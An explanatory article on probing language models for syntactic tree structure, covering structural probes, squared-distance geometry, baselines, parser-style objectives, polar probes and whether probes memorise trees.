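# What probing for hierarchical structure teaches about validating interpretability claims

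## What does it mean to say that a network represents a tree?

To probe a neural network for hierarchical structure, researchers take a network already trained on some task, such as predicting missing words, and record the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. They then train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the sentence's grammatical tree from those numbers. Since about 2018, such probes have recovered trees well enough for many researchers to say that language models represent syntax, the structure by which words combine into phrases and sentences. However, "represent" can mean several things here, and evidence that a network represents a tree in one sense is often not evidence that it does in another.

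### Word vectors and layers

A language model represents each word of its input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave every word in the vocabulary one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank account". Later networks start with a fixed vector for each word and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for the word from the previous layer's vectors for that word and the words around it, so after a few layers the vector for "bank" depends on the rest of the sentence. A word vector in these networks is therefore specific to one word in one sentence at one layer.

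Much of the work on trees used three networks, all small and old by now. ELMo (Allen Institute for AI, 2018) combines two recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, one from left to right and the other from right to left. BERT (Google, 2018) learned mainly by predicting hidden words from the context on both sides. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) learned to predict the next word from the words before it. A word vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in ELMo and the larger BERT. None of the three was trained on parse trees.

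### Two kinds of tree

John Hewitt's post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The chef is out of food, even though the sentence contains the string "the store was out of food". To understand this, a reader has to work out which words belong together, and linguists draw that grouping in two main ways.

A constituency tree puts words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Brackets can show it:

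`[[The chef [who [ran [to [the store]]]]] [was [out [of food]]]]`

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) defines a dependency tree by directed relations between pairs of words, without using phrases. Each word attaches to one other word, its head, except the root, the single word at the top of the tree. In the chef sentence, the root is "was".

| Word | Head | Depth in the tree | Places away from "was" |
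|---|---|---|---|
| The | chef | 2 | 7 |
| chef | was | 1 | 6 |
| who | ran | 3 | 5 |
| ran | chef | 2 | 4 |
| to | ran | 3 | 3 |
| the | store | 5 | 2 |
| store | to | 4 | 1 |
| was | (root) | 0 | 0 |
| out | was | 1 | 1 |
| of | out | 2 | 2 |
| food | of | 3 | 3 |

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path that joins them, and a word's depth is its tree distance from the root. "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four edges away in the tree, while "chef" is six places before "was" but one edge away. Distance and depth together determine the whole tree, because any two words at distance 1 share an edge and the deeper of the two is the dependent.

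The table follows one convention among several. Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme that prefers content words as heads, would attach "store" directly to "ran" and make "to" a dependent of "store". Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, note that conversion between syntactic frameworks is usually heuristic and loses information, so the tree of a sentence always means its tree under some scheme.

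The trees that researchers use for training and scoring come mostly from treebanks, which are collections of sentences that annotators have analyzed grammatically. For English, the textbook chapter *Grammars and Syntactic Processing* names the Penn Treebank for phrase trees and the English Web Treebank for dependency trees. Researchers also use rules to convert the Penn Treebank's phrase trees into dependency trees.

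### Why word order is not enough

Some strings of words have two readings. In "she saw the man with the telescope", either person may have the telescope, and "old men and women" may or may not include young women. The word order is the same in both readings, so the difference must come from how the words are grouped. Kulmizev and Nivre call this perhaps the most obvious evidence for hierarchical structure.

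Subject-verb agreement provides another kind of evidence, which is easier to turn into an experiment. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Any number of words can separate the subject from its verb, so no rule that looks back a fixed number of words works for every sentence. The rule "agree with the nearest noun" gives the wrong answer whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor.

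Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained a small recurrent network to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, and tested it on about 1.21 million sentences from Wikipedia. It erred in 0.83% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a grasp of sentence structure than it may seem, since a network that received only the common nouns, in order, erred in just 4.2%. About 95% of agreement in ordinary text needs no syntax, because the subject is usually close to the verb or the other nouns happen to match it in number.

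On the hard cases, where the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network erred 6.5% of the time with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, while the noun-only network erred 46.4% of the time. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6% and the noun-only network's was as high as 84%. The full network was trained explicitly on agreement. When Linzen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the harder cases, but two years later Gulordava and colleagues got good results from next-word training too.

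Success on attractors shows that a network keeps track of the subject somehow, but not how. The network could store a complete tree in its vectors, or just the fact that the main subject is plural. Kulmizev and Nivre make the related point that agreement is only one of the ways a language marks its structure, and that in English it is mostly a choice between two verb forms. To find out whether the network represents a tree, researchers have to look at the vectors.

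### Probes and baselines

Probes are older than the work on trees. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to two studies of 2015 that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. The procedure has changed little since. Take part of speech as the property. Researchers run a treebank's sentences through the network, whose own weights stay frozen, and save the word vectors from one layer. They pair each vector with the annotators' label, "noun" for "store" and "verb" for "ran", and fit the probe to these pairs. The simplest probe is linear:

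$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the word vector, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for the labels. For a vector of 768 numbers and 17 parts of speech, $W$ has 13,056 entries. The researchers then score the probe on separate sentences, as *Conditional probing* (2021) describes, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers could do well on its training sentences just by fitting their quirks. A probe for trees needs a different kind of output, because distance is defined between two words. The best-known solution is the structural probe, a linear map trained so that squared distances between the mapped word vectors approximate tree distances.

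Suppose the probe scores 87.8%, the figure Belinkov uses as an example. We can call that high or low only by comparing it with a baseline, a simpler predictor scored in the same way. One baseline always guesses the most common label. Others train the same probe on fixed word vectors, or on the vectors of a network with random weights. The random-network baseline matters more than one might expect, because studies have repeatedly found that probes extract a good deal of information from networks that have learned nothing. Some researchers also report an upper bound, such as human performance or the score of a model built for the labelling task, to show how much room for improvement remains.

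For trees, the obvious baseline is a chain that links every word to the next. In the chef sentence, the chain gets seven of the ten edges right, but it misses the edge between "chef" and "was", which shows who has no food. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) reports that the chain recovers 48.9% of edges over the test sentences of the Penn Treebank. Hewitt and Manning also passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, and a probe on the result recovered 59.8%. A score of 60% on this test is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned any syntax, even though most of the edges are correct.

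### Decodable, specific, used

The sentence "BERT represents the parse tree" can stand for three claims.

The weakest claim is that the tree is **decodable**, meaning that a probe trained on the vectors predicts the trees of new sentences better than suitable baselines do. Decodability depends on the kind of probe. Hewitt's post describes a probing study as answering a proxy question, whether the network encodes a phenomenon in a form that the chosen probe can extract. A low score may then mean that the information is missing or that the probe was too simple to extract it.

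A stronger claim is that the decoded structure is **specific**, meaning that it is the tree itself rather than something correlated with it. Neighbouring words often share an edge, and "the" nearly always attaches to a noun shortly after it, so a probe that picked up only word identities and positions would get many edges right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a simpler example: common and rare words differ in their typical parts of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be picking up frequency. An average score over ordinary sentences cannot rule this out because such cues usually agree with the correct structure, which is also why Linzen and colleagues' noun-only network did so well. Sentences in which the cues and the tree disagree are much more informative.

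The third claim is that the network **uses** the tree. If it does, changing the part of the vectors that encodes the tree should change the output to match the new tree. For example, suppose someone edits the vectors for "The keys to the cabinet" so that they encode "cabinet" rather than "keys" as the subject. A network that uses the tree for agreement should now give "is" a higher probability than "are".

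A network can contain a perfectly decodable tree without using it, as an invented case shows. Suppose an engineer takes a working next-word predictor and adds fifty extra slots to every word vector at some middle layer. A parser, a program that computes trees, fills the slots. Each edge of the sentence's tree gets one slot, which holds 1 for a word if the edge lies on the path from that word up to the root, and 0 otherwise. "Store" has four ones and "chef" has one. The squared distance between two words' slots then equals their tree distance exactly, so a linear probe can recover every tree without error. The structure is also specific, since it came straight from a parser. But the engineer has set the later layers to multiply these slots by zero, so erasing them, or overwriting them with the tree of a different sentence, changes none of the network's predictions.

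Ordinary training can also leave information in the vectors that the task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of networks, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was hardly any better, at 80% to 83%, for networks trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When one network was trained on the full data, starting with random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

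These were small recurrent and bag-of-words models, and tense is a much simpler property than a tree. The experiment shows that the task did not require tense, which is slightly weaker than showing that the networks ignored it. But it still shows that a good probing score for a property does not establish that the network uses it.

In philosophy, Harding (2023) draws a similar distinction in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Harding illustrates the third criterion with a version of BERT that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The first two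 criteria correspond closely to decodable and used. Specificity is not a separate criterion on her list and comes from practical problems with probing.

Two papers question the need for the criterion of possible error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes. For trees the disagreement makes little practical difference, because an output that goes wrong as a mistaken parse would predict is also good evidence that the network uses the tree. Harding also ties representation to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* raises the more serious objection that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. That loss is real, but an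 experiment can only test whether a network uses a representation for a particular task. A network might rely on its tree to choose verb forms and ignore it when judging whether a film review is favourable.

### Why trees are a good test case

Researchers now make claims of this kind about much more than grammar. They probe language models for beliefs and for signs of hidden dangerous behaviour, and some hope to use the results to judge whether a system is safe. Barez and colleagues accept probes as detectors and as a source of hypotheses, but they list evaluating safety or alignment from probing results as an inappropriate use.

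Trees allow a stricter check than most of these targets. An eleven-word sentence has 55 pairs of words, and the annotation gives a distance for each, so researchers can see which parts of a structure a probe gets wrong. Linguists can also write sentences that separate the tree from word order, and a change in the tree often predicts a particular change in output, such as "is" for "are". Researchers have no equivalent of a treebank for a model's beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* says that checking whether a model uses a representation is straightforward for a linguistic property and much harder for beliefs, because nobody knows the overall procedure the model follows to turn beliefs into answers.

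## How does a structural probe read a tree out of word vectors?

Hewitt and Manning looked for trees in the distances between word vectors. If the straight-line distances between the vectors matched the tree distances between the words, linking every pair of words at distance 1 would rebuild the tree.

Distances between raw word vectors are unlikely to match distances in the parse tree well, because the vectors also encode word meaning and other information the network uses. The probe therefore first multiplies each vector by a matrix, which can shrink or discard directions unrelated to syntax, and then measures the distances.

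### One matrix for every sentence

Call the matrix $B$. It has $k$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m$ is the length of a word vector, so it turns a vector $h$ into a list $Bh$ of $k$ numbers. The probe's prediction for the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the numbers in $B$ to bring these predictions close to the tree distances $d_T$ in the treebank:

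$$\min_B \sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\right|$$

The inner sum runs over the pairs of words in a sentence $s$. Dividing by the square of the sentence's length keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the total.

The probe uses the same $B$ for every sentence and applies it to each word vector separately. If "store" ends up far from "was" in the chef sentence and close to it in "the store was closed", the difference must come from the word vectors. This makes the probe much more limited than a parser that can use the whole sentence, although a square $B$ for the larger BERT still has about 1.05 million adjustable numbers. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for the probe to learn the tree itself.

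Distances don't show which end of an edge is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a mapped vector, $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$, approximates the word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, where they showed geometrically that plain distances can't represent most trees.

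The word "chef" in our sentence has three neighbours in the tree: "The", "was" and "ran". Each is at distance 1 from "chef", and any two of them are at distance 2 from each other. Suppose we place the four words as points whose straight-line distances match these. "The" and "was" are 2 apart and each is 1 away from "chef", so "chef" must be the midpoint between them. By the same argument, "chef" is the midpoint between "The" and "ran". But then "was" and "ran" are at the same point, directly opposite "The", and the distance between them is 0 instead of 2. Adding dimensions doesn't change this. Only a tree without branches, a simple chain, can be placed so that the distances match.

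Squared distances have no such problem. If "chef" is at the origin and its three neighbours are at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), each neighbour is at squared distance 1 from "chef", and any two neighbours are at squared distance 1 + 1 = 2 from each other.

This works for any tree. Place the root at the origin, give each edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and place each word at its head's position plus the vector of the edge between them. For the path from "was" to "store", which has four edges, the result is:

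| Word | Position | Squared distance from "was" | Plain distance from "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| chef | (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| ran | (1,1,0,0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| to | (1,1,1,0) | 3 | 1.73 |
| store | (1,1,1,1) | 4 | 2 |

"Chef" and "store" differ in the last three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, the number of edges between them. In general, going from one word to another adds or subtracts one unit vector for each edge on the path. These vectors are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the total is the number of edges. Since "was" is the root and sits at the origin, the squared length of each word's vector is also its depth, which the depth probe predicts. The invented network with fifty extra slots stored its trees in this form.

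No power smaller than 2 works for all trees. Suppose the power is 1.5 and a word has five neighbours, each at distance 1. In any number of dimensions, at least one pair of neighbours will be at most 1.58 apart. Raising 1.58 to the power 1.5 gives just under 2, but the tree distance between two neighbours is exactly 2, so that pair is too close. Coenen and colleagues prove that every power below 2 fails this way once a word has enough neighbours. Powers above 2 can represent any tree, but Coenen and colleagues know of no comparably simple description of the resulting shapes.

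A trained network may not need a parser to assign perpendicular vectors, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other. Coenen and colleagues show that if each word sits at its head's position plus a random step of about unit length, squared distances still match tree distances on average. With 1,024 dimensions, two words at a tree distance of 4 have a squared distance of 4, give or take about 0.18. So a network could build a roughly correct tree from local information by moving each word's vector to a position defined by its head.

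BERT's vectors fit this ideal only loosely. In the ideal case, every edge has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's trained probe to layer 16 of the larger BERT and found that the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

Using squared rather than plain distance matters during training because it makes the target possible to reach. It doesn't affect which tree the trained probe produces, because the next step uses only the order of the distances, and taking square roots doesn't change that order.

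### From distances to edges

Predicted distances are never exactly 1, so the probe can't build the tree by linking all the words at distance 1. Hewitt and Manning instead use the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds this tree by starting from any word and repeatedly linking the unconnected word closest to one already connected.

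Suppose a probe gives the following distances for the five words on our path. The numbers are invented and include one large mistake. The distance between "store" and "was", which are next to each other in the sentence, is much too small.

| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 1 | 1.6 |
| chef, ran | 1 | 1.2 |
| ran, to | 1 | 0.9 |
| to, store | 1 | 1.1 |
| ran, was | 2 | 2.3 |
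| chef, to | 2 | 2.1 |
| ran, store | 2 | 1.8 |
| to, was | 3 | 2.4 |
| chef, store | 3 | 2.6 |
| store, was | 4 | 1.4 |

The procedure starts from "was" and connects it to the closest word, "store", which is 1.4 away. Of the words still unconnected, "to" is the closest to a connected word, at 1.1 from "store", so it attaches to "store". "Ran" then attaches to "to", which is 0.9 away. "Chef" is last, and it attaches to "ran" because it is 1.2 from "ran" and 1.6 from "was". The predicted edges are was–store, store–to, to–ran and ran–chef.

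The true edges are was–chef, chef–ran, ran–to and to–store. The predicted tree contains three of the four, so its undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is 75%. If the probe also gets the sentence's other six edges right, its score rises to 90%, even though its tree wrongly connects "was out of food" to the store instead of the chef.

Hewitt and Manning's second measure uses all the distances rather than only the edges. For each word, they rank the other words by predicted distance and by tree distance, then compute the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. For "was" in the example, the tree ranks the other words in the order chef, ran, to, store, while the probe ranks them store, chef, ran, to, giving a correlation of −0.2. One bad distance results in a single wrong edge on the first measure but lowers the second much more,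 at least for the words involved.

### What Hewitt and Manning found

They trained a separate probe for each layer of ELMo and of both sizes of BERT, and tested them on held-out sentences from the Penn Treebank. The table shows selected layers, with baselines in the lower half. The last column is the share of sentences in which the depth probe identified the correct root.

| Word vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Correct root (%) |
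|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| Averages of nearby words' fixed vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Left-to-right chain (no probe) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |

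The most informative comparison is between ELMo's first layer and the untrained recurrent layer, because they differ only in training. The gap of 17 points is therefore due to what ELMo learned. The context-free vectors do worse than the chain because they don't record a word's position in the sentence. The probe still identifies the root from them in over half of the sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and the word alone is often enough to tell that it is one.

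Hewitt and Manning also varied $k$, the number of dimensions that $B$ maps into. This caps the rank of $B$, the number of independent directions in the word vector that the probe can use. For all three networks, UUAS stopped improving at about the same rank, 64 or 128 out of the 768 or 1,024 available, which they noted as a curiosity. An exact version of the perpendicular construction needs one dimension per edge, so 64 dimensions are enough for a sentence of up to 65 words. This doesn't explain why UUAS stopped improving there, because the network has to reuse those dimensions for every sentence. Rank 64 has since become a common setting. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses it with the original squared distance and absolute-error objective.

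### What they claimed

Hewitt and Manning conclude that for ELMo and BERT, but not for the baselines, one linear map makes the squared distance between word vectors approximate tree distance, and another makes their squared length approximate depth. They call this evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry".

The structural probe tests whether a tree can be decoded from word vectors in one particular form, as distances between all pairs of words, including those far apart in the tree. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network probe to parse better than theirs, and reviewers had suggested predicting each word's head directly, as many parsers do. They kept the stricter test because they wanted to know whether the vectors encode all of those distances.

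They also saw an advantage in using distances where annotation schemes disagree, as with "to the store", because a network could follow a different scheme from the treebank's and still keep most distances roughly the same.

They didn't test whether the networks use the trees, but they pointed out that tree distance could explain subject-verb agreement, because a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any attractor. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates this with four sentences that put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. In the trees recovered from the larger BERT, the subject and verb stay close, even when other edges are plainly wrong, such as one attaching "the" to a verb. Much the same happens when the verb is wrongly plural, which suggests that the probe isn't just pairing the verb with a noun of matching number. But these are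 only a few examples, and BERT had the verb in its input, so it didn't have to predict it.

More recently, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, 2026) trained rank-64 probes on five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They found that recovery varies widely between grammatical relations and falls as the two words get further apart in the sentence. They add that nobody has yet proven that the models use the encoding these probes detect.

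### The same matrix, trained as a parser

Does the unusual training objective do any good? Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix $B$ and the distance formula and replaced only the objective, borrowing one from an older type of parser. For each training sentence, it compares the total predicted distance along the correct tree with the total along the minimum spanning tree:

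$$\ell(B)=\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{correct tree}} d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\;-\;\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{minimum tree}} d_B(h_i,h_j)^2$$

In the invented example, the edge lengths of the correct tree add up to 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 1.1 = 4.8 and those of the minimum spanning tree to 4.6, so the parser's loss is 0.2. Moving "was" slightly closer to "chef", or slightly further from "store", would bring the loss to zero. The structural probe's errors over the same ten pairs add up to 5.2, and they reach zero only when every distance is right, including the distance of 4 between "store" and "was". The parser only has to put linked words near each other and other words further apart.

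Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the structural probe and the parser on nine languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT that Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When they replaced the raw distances with distances along each method's predicted tree, the difference in correlation shrank to an average of 0.0006 in the parser's favour.

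Each method did better on the measure closer to its own training objective, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues say is unsurprising. The disagreement is about which measure matters. They tentatively recommend UUAS because parsing researchers understand it well, and argue that anyone who introduces a new measure has to justify it. One of their reviewers objected that building the tree constraint into training makes it impossible to say whether the probe discovered trees on its own. They replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances.

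It seems more useful to treat the structural probe and the parser as tests of different claims. The parser is the better test of how much of the tree a linear map can recover, because it recovers more. Hewitt and Manning's claim concerned the distances between all pairs of words, so the parser's higher UUAS is irrelevant to it. The comparison does show that UUAS can't be read as the amount of syntax in a network, since changing only the objective, with the same network and probe size, can shift the score by 11 points. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) treats the parser as another probe, calling it the "perceptron probe", and says that probes differ from parsers mainly in what researchers intend to do with them.

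### A non-linear probe

Another possible limitation is that $B$ is linear, and there is no obvious reason for a network to store syntax in a form that suits linear maps. A neural network probe would avoid this limit, but it would have many more parameters, which makes for an unfair comparison. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, found a way to change the distance without adding parameters. Their most successful version uses a radial basis function (RBF), a bell-shaped measure of similarity:

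$$d(h_i,h_j)^2=2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

On multilingual BERT, this raised UUAS in all six languages tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and by 8.44 points in Tamil. Two other non-linear distances brought no consistent gain. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. They also note that the formula resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which sets how much one word's vector draws on another's in each layer.

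However, the scores don't show that the encoding is non-linear. For any given $B$, the new distance rises whenever the linear distance does, so both put the pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. A linear probe with the same $B$ would therefore recover the same trees, so the gain must come from a better $B$. Training probably found a better one because the new squared distance can never exceed 2, so it barely changes once words are far apart and training concentrates on words that are close, as White and colleagues observe. They also added regularisation, a penalty on large or complex matrices, which may account for some of the gain. If so, the result resembles the parser's, in that an objective that gives less weight to long distances recovers more edges. As with the parser, the English distance correlation fell, from 0.738 to 0.721.

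### Adding heads and labels

The edges of the trees so far have no labels. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same tree distances between corresponding positions but differ in which noun is the subject. Depth gives each edge's direction but not its type of relation.

*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) introduced DepProbe, which adds a second matrix that uses each word's vector to predict its relation to its head. The prediction is one of the 37 relation types in Universal Dependencies, such as "subject", "determiner" or "root". The word with the highest probability for "root" becomes the root of the tree, and the probe builds outward from it by repeatedly adding the closest unconnected word. Every edge points away from the root, so DepProbe needs no depth matrix. It has about 127,000 parameters, compared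 with 197,000 for an earlier probe that got directions from depth and had no labels.

The labelled attachment score (LAS) is a stricter measure that includes labels. It is the share of words with both the correct head and the correct relation. Over 13 languages, DepProbe averaged 60 on multilingual BERT, while a full parser that adjusted 183 million parameters, including BERT's own, reached 88. The probe came close to the parser on relations expressed by a small set of words, such as determiners and other function words, and fell behind where many different words can fill the role. This is a reason for caution about the labels, because some correct ones need little knowledge of the sentence. The second matrix takes one word vector at a time, and a word like "the" nearly always has the same relation.

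### Reading the relation from the direction

The polar probe uses the same map to recover both the distance between two words and the label of the relation linking them. It builds on a suggestion by Chi and colleagues, described in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), that the difference between two linked words' mapped vectors may encode their relation. If so, the vector from a verb to its subject should point in about the same direction in every sentence.

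Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a single matrix on the structural probe's objective and a second one that compares pairs of edges. The second objective pushes the cosine of the angle between two edges' difference vectors towards 1 if the edges have the same relation and towards 0 if they don't, so that different relations end up perpendicular. The average of a relation's difference vectors gives its typical direction. To label a new edge, the probe picks the relation whose direction is closest to parallel with the edge's difference vector, whichever way it points. The sign of the cosine between them shows which word is the head, since the step from "was" to "chef" is the exact reverse of the step from "chef" to "was".

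At layer 16 of each model, the labeled attachment score on English web text was 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. BERT-large scored highest despite being the oldest and smallest of the three, probably because its vector for a word reflects the words on both sides. Llama and Mistral use only the preceding words, so their vector for "chef" can't depend on a verb that comes later. The probe worked best with 128 dimensions, consistent with the rank results from 2019.

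Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how well the directions alone separate the relations, on a scale where chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The polar probe scored 95%, compared with 50% on a randomly initialised model. The raw vectors scored 80% without a probe, probably because words cluster by part of speech, which reveals many relations.

The polar probe recovered about as many edges as the structural probe, but the two objectives can conflict. The perpendicular construction gives every edge its own direction, while the polar probe gives all edges with the same relation the same direction. In "old red car", both adjectives have the same relation to "car", so a perfect polar code would put them at the same point, one step from "car". Their distance would be 0, but their tree distance is 2, so no map can satisfy both objectives exactly for sentences like this.

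The same limit appears outside grammar. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models short descriptions of relations, such as which object is to the left of which, who is whose mother, or which metro stop follows which. They shuffled the statements, then listed all the entities in a fixed order at the end and took the vectors from that list, so that a probe couldn't infer distance in the structure from distance in the text. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers, and about 32 dimensions were enough for most of that performance. Probes on a randomly initialised version scored close to 0, a much cleaner baseline than the 59.8% that an untrained layer reaches on English syntax.

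They also intervened on the model, which Hewitt and Manning hadn't done. Adding a relation's direction to the vector of the correct answer, or subtracting it, changed the probability that the model gave that answer. This is some evidence that the model uses these directions, though for relations in artificial descriptions rather than for parse trees. Accuracy fell as the structures grew, and for some kinds of description, adding two entities cut the score for relation types by more than half. Family trees raise the adjective problem again, because three sisters are all siblings of each other and no single direction can lead from each of them to both of the others. The researchers therefore gave "sibling" no direction and trained the probe only on its distances.

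## Is the tree in the vectors, or does the probe learn it?

If a structural probe is fitted to a single sentence, a perfect reproduction of that sentence's tree is no evidence about the network, because the probe could have reproduced any other tree just as well.

To see why, suppose we take a sentence of $n$ words with vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and subtract the first vector from each of the others. The word vectors are affinely independent if none of the resulting $n-1$ differences can be built by scaling and adding the rest. The chef sentence has eleven words, so it gives ten differences, which are independent in 768 dimensions barring an unlikely coincidence.

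A linear map can send independent vectors anywhere. So pick any tree over the eleven words, and use the perpendicular construction to give each word a position $p_i$, such that squared distances between positions equal tree distances. Some matrix $B$ then satisfies

$$B(h_i-h_1)=p_i-p_1\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Subtracting the equation for word $j$ from the equation for word $i$ removes the first word, and taking squared lengths gives

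$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2=d_T(w_i,w_j).$$

The argument holds even if the tree is incorrect. One matrix fits the annotators' tree, another fits a tree in which the store is out of food, and a third fits a chain of the words in alphabetical order. The argument also holds if the vectors are random numbers rather than the output of a trained network.

### How many trees can one matrix memorise?

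The same argument covers several sentences at once if all their differences are linearly independent. A sentence of 20 words has 19 differences, so a matrix acting on 768 dimensions can fit arbitrary trees for 40 such sentences. The guarantee fails at the 41st, because 779 differences can't all be independent in 768 dimensions. Beyond that point, a change to $B$ that improves the fit for one sentence will usually disturb the fit for others.

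The Penn Treebank's training portion has 39,832 sentences, about a thousand times as many. A rank-64 probe on 768 dimensions has 64 × 768 = 49,152 parameters. If every sentence had 20 words, each would have 190 word pairs, for a total of about 7.6 million, or 154 per parameter. The pairs are not independent, since the 19 edges in a sentence's parse tree determine all 190 distances, but even the edges outnumber the parameters by 15 to 1.

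Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested whether probes memorise trees. They assigned a randomly generated tree to each sentence in the English Web Treebank and trained structural probes on the larger BERT to reproduce these trees. Even on the training sentences, the correlation between predicted and random tree distances reached only 0.24, compared with 0.84 for real dependency trees on sentences the probe hadn't seen. For depth, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.86. They suspect that part of the 0.24 comes from properties that all trees share, such as the fact that two words one edge away from a third are two edges from each other.

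A structural probe doesn't store a treebank sentence by sentence, and a high score on new sentences means that it has found something general. However, new sentences are mostly made of words from the training data, and a probe that picks up only word identities and positions can still get many of their edges right. Such a probe would have learned its rough grammar from the treebank, not from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise the general worry that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve everything in the input.

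### Networks that have learned nothing

One way to test how much a probe can do by itself is to train it on vectors from an untrained network. The architecture and sentences stay the same, but the weights are random. The probe's performance then comes from its own training, the words, and the way the architecture mixes them.

Hewitt and Manning took their probe's failure on ELMo's context-free vectors as confirmation that it can't simply learn to parse. This is a weak test, since those vectors don't record word order and no probe could parse from them. Their untrained recurrent layer, on which the probe scored 59.8%, is a better test. They found that the resulting trees were mostly simple deviations from the left-to-right chain.

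Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had already found that untrained networks do surprisingly well on simpler tasks. They trained recurrent networks on several objectives, including translation and next-word prediction, then trained small neural networks as probes on their representations. The probes predicted either parts of speech or supertags, which are 1,327 detailed labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags.

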